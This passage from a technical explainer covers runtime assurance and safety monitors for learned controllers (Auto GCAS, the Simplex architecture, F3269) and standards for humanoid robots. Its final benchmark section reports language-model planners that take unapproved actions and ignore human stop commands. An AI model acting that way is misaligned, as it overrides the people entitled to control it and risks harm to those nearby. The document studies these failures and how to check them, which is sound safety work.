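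v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² − 2a(M − S)) − aT_r − v_h

The new term, a, is the robot's braking rate, 3.33 m/s² in this example. At 1.19 m, the formula returns 1.0 m/s, as it should. At 0.8 m, it allows about 0.52 m/s, and at 0.46 m the robot must stop.

A real installation can be simpler. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that watches an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows linearly as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. In the worked example, changing the speed linearly between 0.46 m and 1.19 m would keep the robot at or below the permitted speed throughout that range.

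The result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. At that speed, the example's 1.19 m falls to 0.87 m, which is enough only if nobody walks faster. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticise standard systems for assuming that people move at a constant speed, which causes unnecessary stops. Their controller uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would come during a worst-case stop. Unnecessary stops can also be a safety problem if workers bypass the scanner to avoid them, and Part 2 now includes guidance on preventing this at stations where people load parts by hand.

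*Power and force limiting* is the alternative to keeping people at a distance. It allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. The permitted speed is lower when the robot's moving parts are heavier or when they could hit a stiffer part of the person's body. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or ordinary fences to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

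### Why the learned controller stays outside

These calculations use the person's position, the robot's speed and how quickly it can stop, but not the robot's plan. A *learned controller*, one trained on data, can therefore choose the robot's movements without being part of the safety function. If it sends the arm towards a worker, the safety system brakes just as it would if an error in a conventional program had caused the movement.

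Putting the learned controller inside the safety function would require evidence that is very hard to obtain. Testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur at a rate below one in a million per hour. A single machine would need more than 340 years to complete the test, and retraining the model could make the results obsolete. For conventional hardware, engineers can avoid such tests by calculating failure rates from known parts. No comparable method exists for a large neural network. TR 5469 points out that the parameters of such networks are often too complex for people to analyse and verify.

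The gap between the two kinds of reliability is also large. The agent in the earlier expected-loss example made ten errors a day, or about 0.4 an hour. Even if only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the rate would still be about 400 times the upper limit for level d. The company can still use such a controller if a separate safety system covers the dangerous errors.

TR 5469 describes this arrangement as a supervision function that keeps an AI system within a safe envelope. It warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter and adds nothing. Limiting the current command is also not enough for a moving machine, because the machine cannot respond instantly. The separation formula therefore includes the distance that both the person and the robot will cover before the robot stops.

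A human supervisor is another option, but can make things worse. In the report's example, a self-driving car slows down for black ice, and the driver takes over because they have not noticed the ice and do not understand why the car is being so careful.

### AI inside a safety function

According to TR 5469, mature safety standards did not yet cover AI in 2024, and some explicitly forbade it. The report's own scheme grades each use of AI by how directly it affects safety:

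| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions, such as some diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have isolated it |

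The next step in the scheme is to determine whether engineers can show that the technology is fit for that use. They may be able to do this with existing standards alone or by filling the gaps with extra methods. If neither approach works, there is no known adequate way to reduce the risk at levels A to C, according to the report. At level D, existing standards are enough for any technology, and this is the only level at which the AI may keep learning while it runs. This gives companies a strong reason to isolate a general-purpose model rather than try to certify it.

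Isolating the safety function is difficult because a planner can affect it without changing its settings. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system activates. A planner that repeatedly swings the arm towards people triggers the protective stop many times a day, so a fault in that stop is much more likely to lead to an injury. Operators should probably treat a rise in protective stops as a warning about the planner, even if every stop works.

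The scheme also complicates the claim that AI that acts needs stricter rules. Suppose one neural network plans the arm's movements and another uses camera images to estimate where people are. The second network only analyses, but if the robot's speed limit depends on its estimates, it is part of the safety function and must meet the full requirements. The planner, which moves the arm, can remain at level D if engineers isolate it properly. ISO 10218 and TR 5469 would therefore require stronger evidence of safety for the analytical network than for the planner.

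That burden includes speed as well as accuracy. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the distance calculation must use worst-case processing times and allow for hardware faults. In the worked example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance. If the camera network usually answers in 0.1 seconds but sometimes takes 0.5, the distance rises from 1.19 m to 2.23 m, and the robot has to keep that longer distance all the time.

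TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use this part together with the existing safety standards. According to BSI, the series also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The series was still being developed in 2026. ISS's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Serbian standards body, gives 11 April 2026 as the closing date for comments on a draft of the third part, which contains examples.

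### Harmful tasks that pass every check

A robot can keep a safe distance from people, stay below its force limits and still cause harm. Suppose a robot packs medicines and its planner confuses two similar bottles. The robot is moving at 0.25 m/s and nobody is within two metres, so no safety function stops it, but a patient may later take the wrong drug. The scanner measures where people are, and its readings would be the same if the robot were packing the right bottles.

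Better sensors alone would not solve this, because someone has to identify a hazard before an engineer can build a safety function for it. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that protects against "a specific hazardous event". Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers intended use and the misuse that an integrator can reasonably foresee. An integrator can manage that list for a robot that welds the same car door all day, but a general-purpose model that accepts instructions in ordinary language could be given a task that nobody considered in the risk assessment. Because the standard counts the task program as part of the application, a new task may also undermine the original validation, even though the arm, the scanner and the speed limits are the same.

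An integrator can deal with this by restricting the planner to tasks that the risk assessment already covers. The robot may then choose how to pick up a bottle, but it cannot decide to start handling solvents. This keeps the assessment valid but removes much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

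## Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft: how runtime assurance works

Most safety functions on a factory robot stop it, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore briefly takes control from the pilot, pulls up and hands control back. Auto GCAS is a well-documented example of runtime assurance, although it overrides a person rather than an automated controller.

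The US military calls a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground "controlled flight into terrain". It often happens because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Older systems could also predict these crashes but only warned the pilot, whereas newer ones act to prevent them. Neither kind is AI, but they illustrate the difference between systems that advise and systems that act.

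*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which warnings could not help the pilot. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times, but the student could not hear them. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

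### How Auto GCAS takes control and gives it back

The system repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude (the direction in which it points and leans), and checks that the sensors are working.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in an onboard terrain database and adds a safety buffer.
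4. If the recovery path clears the buffered terrain, it does nothing.
5. If the path touches the buffer, it takes control, rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5g.
6. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The second step checks whether the aircraft still has room to escape, which allows Auto GCAS to wait until that room is about to run out. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that projected the current dive would interrupt many of these manoeuvres. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, Auto GCAS prompts the pilot to act before it intervenes.

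Fighters use only one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their own training. One is enough because fighters climb very well. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, explains that slower aircraft with less power need at least three choices: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

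### Why preventing collisions comes last

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that can fly the aircraft can also crash it. Hobbs and colleagues mention the danger of a navigation failure that makes Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, during air-to-air refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. A warning system needs fewer of these precautions because a false warning cannot move the controls.

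The second priority is to avoid interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their timing and anxiety. From their answers, the designers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In a dive like the student's, at roughly 900 feet per second, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet of height in 1.5 seconds.

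One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. They can do this, and can also interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors call for the opposite balance, because reopening for no reason is only a minor annoyance, while closing on someone is dangerous.

This order of priorities suits an aircraft with a trained pilot, who is right nearly all the time. If a sensor fails, Auto GCAS can leave the pilot in charge, and the aircraft is no less safe than before the Air Force installed the system. If an unproven AI model were flying the aircraft, doing nothing would be much harder to defend. Designers would probably want a sensor failure to end the model's control and start a landing or a handover to a person.

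### The record since 2014

The Air Force began fielding the system in autumn 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli arm of the system's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026). According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had not had a crash of this type in the eight or more years since installation.

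The counts of saves come from organisations that built the system, and each save involves a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is clearly right for an unconscious student. Other cases may be less clear, but the 1.5-second limit makes false saves less likely. The total is also plausible given the earlier accident rate. The Air Force lost about 2.6 F-16s a year to ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, and the system has saved about one a year since 2014. The comparison is rough because the number of F-16s, their flying hours and the share with Auto GCAS have all changed.

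The F-35 fighter has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an F-35 programme office estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two types of aircraft.

### The Simplex architecture

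Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers proposed in the 1990s for control systems in general. This architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers trust. A monitor checks for danger, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the machine. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

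Hobbs and colleagues set out the logic as an algorithm. Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates where the command would put the machine and simulates the backup from there. If the backup would avoid every forbidden state and reach a state where it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. This works because the previous check found a safe recovery from the machine's present position, so a machine that starts in a safe state always has a recovery available.

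Like the argument for a factory robot's protective stop, this argument does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands. Engineers could therefore replace a pilot or a conventional autopilot with a neural network, and later update the network, without verifying the safety system again.

Designers must also choose carefully when the backup hands back control. If the main controller resumes as soon as the danger has passed, it may immediately cause the same danger again, making the machine switch rapidly between controllers, which can wear out its motors. Designers can avoid this by making the backup keep control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

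### What ASTM F3269 asks of each part

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned this arrangement into an aviation standard, F3269. According to NASA, its research on coordinating several safety monitors on one drone led to the first edition in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to *design-time assurance*, the usual process of showing before flight that each part of an aircraft is reliable enough. Developers can also combine the two.

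Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the parts of the system in *ASTM F3269*. They were involved in revising the standard and wrote the paper while the revision was still in balloting.

| Part of Simplex | In Auto GCAS | Name in F3269 | What the standard asks of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | The pilot | Complex function | It may lack the usual evidence of reliability |
| Checks on incoming data | Sensor and system tests | Input manager | Check unverified data before the other safety parts use it |
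| Monitor | Path prediction and terrain comparison | Safety monitor | Continuously check the controller, the aircraft's behaviour or both |
| Switching rule | Take over at the buffer, release when clear | RTA switch | Follow a single, unambiguous selection from the monitor |
| Trusted backup | Level the wings and pull up | Recovery function | Keep the aircraft in a safe state |

The more serious the consequences of an autopilot failure, the more rigorously the monitor, switch and backup around it must be assured. If a failure could cause a fatal crash, these parts must meet the most demanding level of design assurance, although the autopilot itself need not. For failures that would be catastrophic on a passenger aircraft, regulators look for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. F3269 therefore keeps the same safety standard for the aircraft as a whole, but relies on proving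 the safety of the parts around the AI, which are simpler and easier to verify.

The standard also has a *coverage* rule, which allows the complex function to operate only at speeds, heights and other conditions where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add one or forbid the function to operate there. Human pilots are treated less strictly. An Air Force pilot may fly an F-16 too slowly for Auto GCAS to activate, but an autopilot that relied on F3269 for its approval could not enter that range without another backup. The difference is reasonable because the Air Force has separate evidence that the pilot can fly.

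One appendix of F3269 describes an AI autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic system as the first backup and the pilot as the second. Another example is an unmanned cargo aircraft that must stay away from populated areas. If it crosses a virtual boundary, the safety system ends the flight before it can reach people. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design in which the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the structure around it is meant to prevent any effect on safety.

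Aviation's rule also covers components that only produce information. Nagarajan and colleagues note, for example, that developers can put the same protection around a program that combines sensor readings. As with the camera network on a factory robot, the required evidence depends on what would happen if the component were wrong.

Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail and software that an attacker can target, and someone still has to verify the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller could do the job or if engineers can test the main controller exhaustively.

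### Safe sets and the braking example

The monitor needs a precise test of whether the machine is safe. It is not enough to check that nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but no driver could stop it in time. A *safe set* therefore contains only those states from which the machine can avoid harm from now on. Engineers often define it with a function h of the machine's state x, which includes its position and speed:

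h(x) ≥ 0

For a car driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) − vτ

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the car's speed, a is its braking rate and τ is the delay before the brakes respond. The formula resembles the one for separation distance around industrial robots, but with a wall in place of a walking person. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a delay of 0.5 seconds.

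| Speed (m/s) | Distance during delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 5.5 | 2.75 | 7.56 | −0.31 |

At 5.5 m/s, the car will hit the wall whatever the monitor does, so the monitor must step in earlier. The value of h reaches zero at about 5.4 m/s.

A Simplex monitor would let the car drive normally until h was close to zero and then brake as hard as possible. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. It is a function h for which the machine can always satisfy this condition:

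dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. The condition lets the safety margin h shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly once it is small. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so h never becomes negative.

In the car example, if u is the car's acceleration, then:

dh/dt = −v − (v/a + τ)u

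The simplest choice is to set α(h) equal to h per second. At 3 m/s, the condition is then −3 − 2u ≥ −6.25, so the car may accelerate at up to about 1.6 m/s². At 4 m/s, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 5 m/s, it must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more. If the main controller's command violates the condition, the safety filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it. The car can always meet the condition while h is at least zero, because braking at the full 2 m/s² makes h grow by 1 m every second.

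That calculation assumes that acceleration changes immediately and treats the delay only as extra margin. The formula for h also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the main controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the monitor orders a stop at 5.4 m/s, the car will reach 6.4 m/s before the brakes respond and will need 13.2 m in all to stop. To allow for this, the monitor would have to step in at about 4.5 m/s, when h is still 2.7 m.

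### Tests of learned controllers

Auto GCAS has protected pilots for more than a decade, but there is less evidence about learned controllers supervised by a monitor. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) tested neural networks that controlled groups of simulated F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions between the aircraft. The result comes with a proof, which is stronger evidence than successful simulations, but the proof applies to real aircraft only if they behave like the model.

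In real flight, the backup has usually been a person. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural network that learned how the aircraft's actual behaviour differed from the designers' model. A safety pilot was ready to take over if it misbehaved, a common arrangement in tests of autonomous vehicles.

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, is a more recent example. AI flew it on more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026, according to *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets. The tests included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 and an escape from a simulated missile. Safety pilots on board never had to use the switch that disengages the AI.

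This is an impressive record for the AI but little evidence about the backup. Sixty flights without an intervention are compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 5% per flight (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Because nobody needed the switch, the flights also did not show whether a safety pilot could use it in time. The post gives distances as short as 2,000 feet and speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed at the shortest distance, the pilot would have had just over a second to react.

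### Three preconditions

Runtime assurance depends on a model of how the machine moves, a definition of safety that the monitor can measure, and a backup that always works. All three are often available for physical machines but usually not for websites.

An inaccurate model can invalidate the monitor's guarantee. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², but the monitor still uses 2 m/s². At 5 m/s, the monitor calculates that the car would stop with 1.25 m to spare. The car actually needs 15 m to stop, and even if it starts an emergency stop immediately, it will hit the wall at about 3.2 m/s. Engineers can address this by requiring the condition to hold for every plausible braking rate. But a monitor that always allowed for 1 m/s² would limit the car to 4 m/s at this distance, even on a dry road. Predictions also become less accurate over longer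 periods, so a long recovery manoeuvre needs a better model or a larger buffer.

The definition of safety has to use quantities that sensors or databases can supply. Auto GCAS can easily compare two heights, but its terrain database does not contain other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions. Measurement errors matter just as much. If the car is travelling at 5 m/s and its sensor reports 10 m when the wall is 8 m away, the monitor calculates that h is 1.25 m, although the true value is −0.75 m. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this weakness by extending the architecture from control to perception.

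Some harms have no such measurement, as when the medicine-packing robot confuses two bottles. A monitor could check barcodes, but only if someone had foreseen the mistake and put them on the bottles.

The backup must work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, because otherwise the monitor could detect a danger but not prevent it. The backup must also leave the machine in a state where it can remain safe. A car can usually stop, but not safely on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can circle at a safe height until it runs short of fuel. A humanoid robot may fall over if its motors stop.

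Separate backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. A single system that considered both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoided both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

The third precondition can be relaxed. Mehmood and colleagues show that the backup controller need not be verified in advance if the monitor checks each recovery plan before relying on it. Even a neural network can propose the plans. If the controller fails to find a new plan, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. The machine must still start with a safe plan, and the monitor needs an accurate model to check whether a plan is safe.

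## Humanoid and household robots run by general-purpose models

By late 2026, AI models could control humanoid robots well enough for trials on real production lines. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that in a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. General-purpose language models are less reliable at this kind of work. The best one in Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

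Manufacturers are also shipping many more humanoids. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number at about 2,500 for 2024 and projects around 82,000 for 2026. It points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of these would probably be harmless, such as a dropped part. But if one mistake in a thousand could injure someone, a single robot would make a dangerous mistake every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 would make 100 dangerous mistakes a day.

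As with software agents, errors compound over a task. If packing a part takes 20 movements and any mistake spoils the job, a robot that gets 99% of movements right will finish 82% of its jobs. To finish 96%, it must get about 99.8% of movements right.

Some buyers may accept a 1% failure rate because the job is dangerous for people. The Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a template for deployment plans, gives the example of a humanoid that connects test plugs carrying several hundred volts to finished battery packs. The sample target is 99% success at no more than 15 seconds per operation. At 15 seconds each, a robot would perform 1,920 operations in eight hours and fail at about 19 of them. That could still be an improvement if the worker it replaces was at risk from electric arcs.

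### Why an emergency stop can be dangerous

Machinery standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors off. This suits an arm on a fixed base, but a two-legged robot needs motor power to stay upright.

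If a humanoid 1.7 m tall lost power and toppled like a rigid post, with its weight spread evenly along its height, the top of its head would hit the floor at √(3gL), where g is 9.81 m/s² and L is the height. That is about 7 m/s, or 28 times the speed limit for the least dangerous class of industrial robot. A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly. But a person standing 1.19 m away, the required distance in the earlier factory example, would be within reach of the fall. The separation formula includes the distance a robot travels while stopping, but not the distance it could reach by falling over afterwards.

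Designers can make the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. This is a category 1 stop, and in the Simplex architecture it would be the trusted backup. Unlike a brake that engages when power fails, it needs a charged battery, working joints and clear ground throughout the movement. A failed knee motor, for example, may make a stop necessary and also prevent the robot from kneeling.

Kneeling also makes the balance controller part of the safety function, because the robot can reach a safe state only if that controller works. On a factory arm, the learned controller can stay outside the safety function. If a neural network keeps a humanoid upright, the robot's manufacturer has to show that the network is reliable enough for a safety function or build a simpler controller that can take over mid-stride. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of this problem,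 but it can't handle stairs or rough ground.

### Robots without a fixed task

The second difficulty is risk assessment, which ISO 10218 bases on a list of tasks. Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled settings, and a household robot that takes spoken instructions meets neither condition.

The number of possible tasks is also enormous. A robot with 20 skills and 50 objects to use them on has 1,000 combinations, and a billion sequences of three steps. Most of these sequences are nonsensical or harmless, but nobody can read through them all to find the dangerous ones. For example, pouring bleach into a bucket is an ordinary cleaning task unless the robot has just poured an acidic cleaner into the same bucket.

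A factory can restrict a robot to tasks that engineers have assessed, but people would buy a household robot largely for its flexibility. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather proposes starting the assessment from how and where the robot is used. In a care home, the assessment could begin with frail residents, hot water and narrow corridors, and set limits on force, speed and access that apply to every task. Such limits work well for hazards that come from the robot's movement, but they would not stop it from running a bath that is far too hot unless someone had also limited the water temperature.

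### ISO 25785-1, ISO 13482 and UL 3300

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in factories. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill that gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they travel on legs, on wheels or by other means.

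The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator entirely controls. This rules out a humanoid that a person always steers remotely, even though it could fall with the same force as an autonomous one. A second part will deal with integration.

Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. DIN lists a planned European version in *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

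ISO is revising ISO 13482, its 2014 standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants in the home. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the proposed revision because it deals with hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. If the final text also lacks these, two manufacturers could follow the same process and accept very different risks.

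UL 3300 is a North American standard for consumer and commercial robots used for service, communication, information, education and entertainment. It is already published, so makers of household robots can test against it while ISO finishes its work.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft by June 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014 edition, under revision |
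| UL 3300 | Consumer and commercial service robots | Published |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Humanoids | Approved, in force from 1 April 2027 |
| China's proposed mandatory standards | Humanoids, among other products | Open for comment until 9 December 2026 |

### China's standards

China has moved faster than ISO on standards for humanoid robots. In February 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry, MIIT, released a standards framework that covers everything from components to ethics, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. In August, MIIT proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that the first six national standards followed in October. RFID世界网's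 *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended standards, which in China means they are voluntary.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of their figures. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 m/s. A robot should update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. It should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for objects that bend or break easily.

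These mostly measure whether the robot can do useful work. A humanoid could meet the grasping requirement and still fail one attempt in ten, which may be acceptable for parcels but not for hot soup. The speed limit protects people from a walking robot but does little to protect them if it falls. E Lei, who works for the organisation that led the drafting of the motion-control standard, describes the figures as minimum requirements and says the standards leave companies free to choose their technology.

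The next group of standards would be mandatory. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on plans for nine standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the list also includes mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would also forbid designs that encourage emotional dependence.

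Several of these rules would make equal sense for a chatbot, and the harm that Megan Garcia alleged in her case against Character Technologies involved no robot. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises the science ministry's guidelines for robot research, which combine similar protections with a requirement that applies specifically to action. Developers should provide ways for a person to take control of a robot and to suspend, adjust or end its operation. Developers of humanoids would still have to work out how to end that operation safely.

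### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added advanced foreign-made robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models therefore cannot get the authorisation generally required for import or sale. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) reports that the rule covers connected ground robots that weigh over 1.9 kg and have navigation software and sensors such as cameras. For a robot to count as American, 65% of its component costs must be domestic, rising to 75% in 2029. Federal purchases are exempt, and companies can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval.

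US officials worry that foreign actors could use imported robots for surveillance or interfere with them remotely. Only remote interference depends on the robot's ability to act. Surveillance depends on what the robot records, so a stationary connected camera would pose the same risk. Neither concern has much to do with whether the robot might fall on someone, so restrictions based on them would exclude a foreign humanoid even if it had better balance than the American ones they allowed.

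From 29 December, China will require export licences for certain legged and wheel-legged robots and related technology, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

### Tests of robots that follow instructions

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language should refuse some of them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) cites SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of safe task planning for embodied agents run by language models, in which even the most cautious system rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks. It also cites RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a robot's plans before the robot acts, which cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. A check outside the model can therefore help a great deal when the danger is visible in the plan.

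*EmbodiedGovBench*, a broader test by the same group (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), ran four planners through 125 scenarios in simulated homes, with 25 each on forbidden actions, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and human override. In one example, a robot has to fetch a mug it cannot see. It could search a cabinet, but the cabinet holds fragile items and opening it requires a supervisor's approval. A planner that opens it without approval and finds the mug completes the task but breaks the rule.

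One planner scores actions by feasibility, in the style of the earlier system SayCan. A second is designed only to complete the task, and a third writes code to combine the robot's skills. The fourth is the second planner with added checks on permissions, changing conditions and software versions, limits on recovery, and a log.

| Planner | Governance score (0 to 1) | Forbidden or unapproved share of actions | Human overrides obeyed | Tasks completed |
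|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility scoring | 0.72 | 5% | 0% | 90% |
| Task only | 0.58 | 34% | 0% | 90% |
| Code-writing | 0.64 | 34% | 40% | 88% |
| Task only, with checks | 0.94 | 0% | 100% | 70% |

The third column comes from the scenarios on forbidden actions, and the fourth from those on human override. The first three planners score almost equally well on task completion, the usual measure in robot benchmarks.

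Task success was 20 percentage points lower with the checks, but this gap overstates how much they reduce useful performance. Nearly half of it comes from the override scenarios, in which a person tells the robot to stop or changes its instructions. The planner with checks completed 52% of those tasks. The task-only planner completed all of them because it had no way to notice the person, and carrying on after being told to stop should not count as success.

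The governance scores have a similar problem in the other direction. Planners score points for checking permissions, noticing upgrades and keeping logs, and the benchmark's designers gave the winning planner a component for each. Two of the rival planners are simplified imitations of published systems, and the language model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. The benchmark still shows what measuring task success leaves out, but it is weak evidence about how a robot from late 2026 would behave.

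### A runtime governance layer

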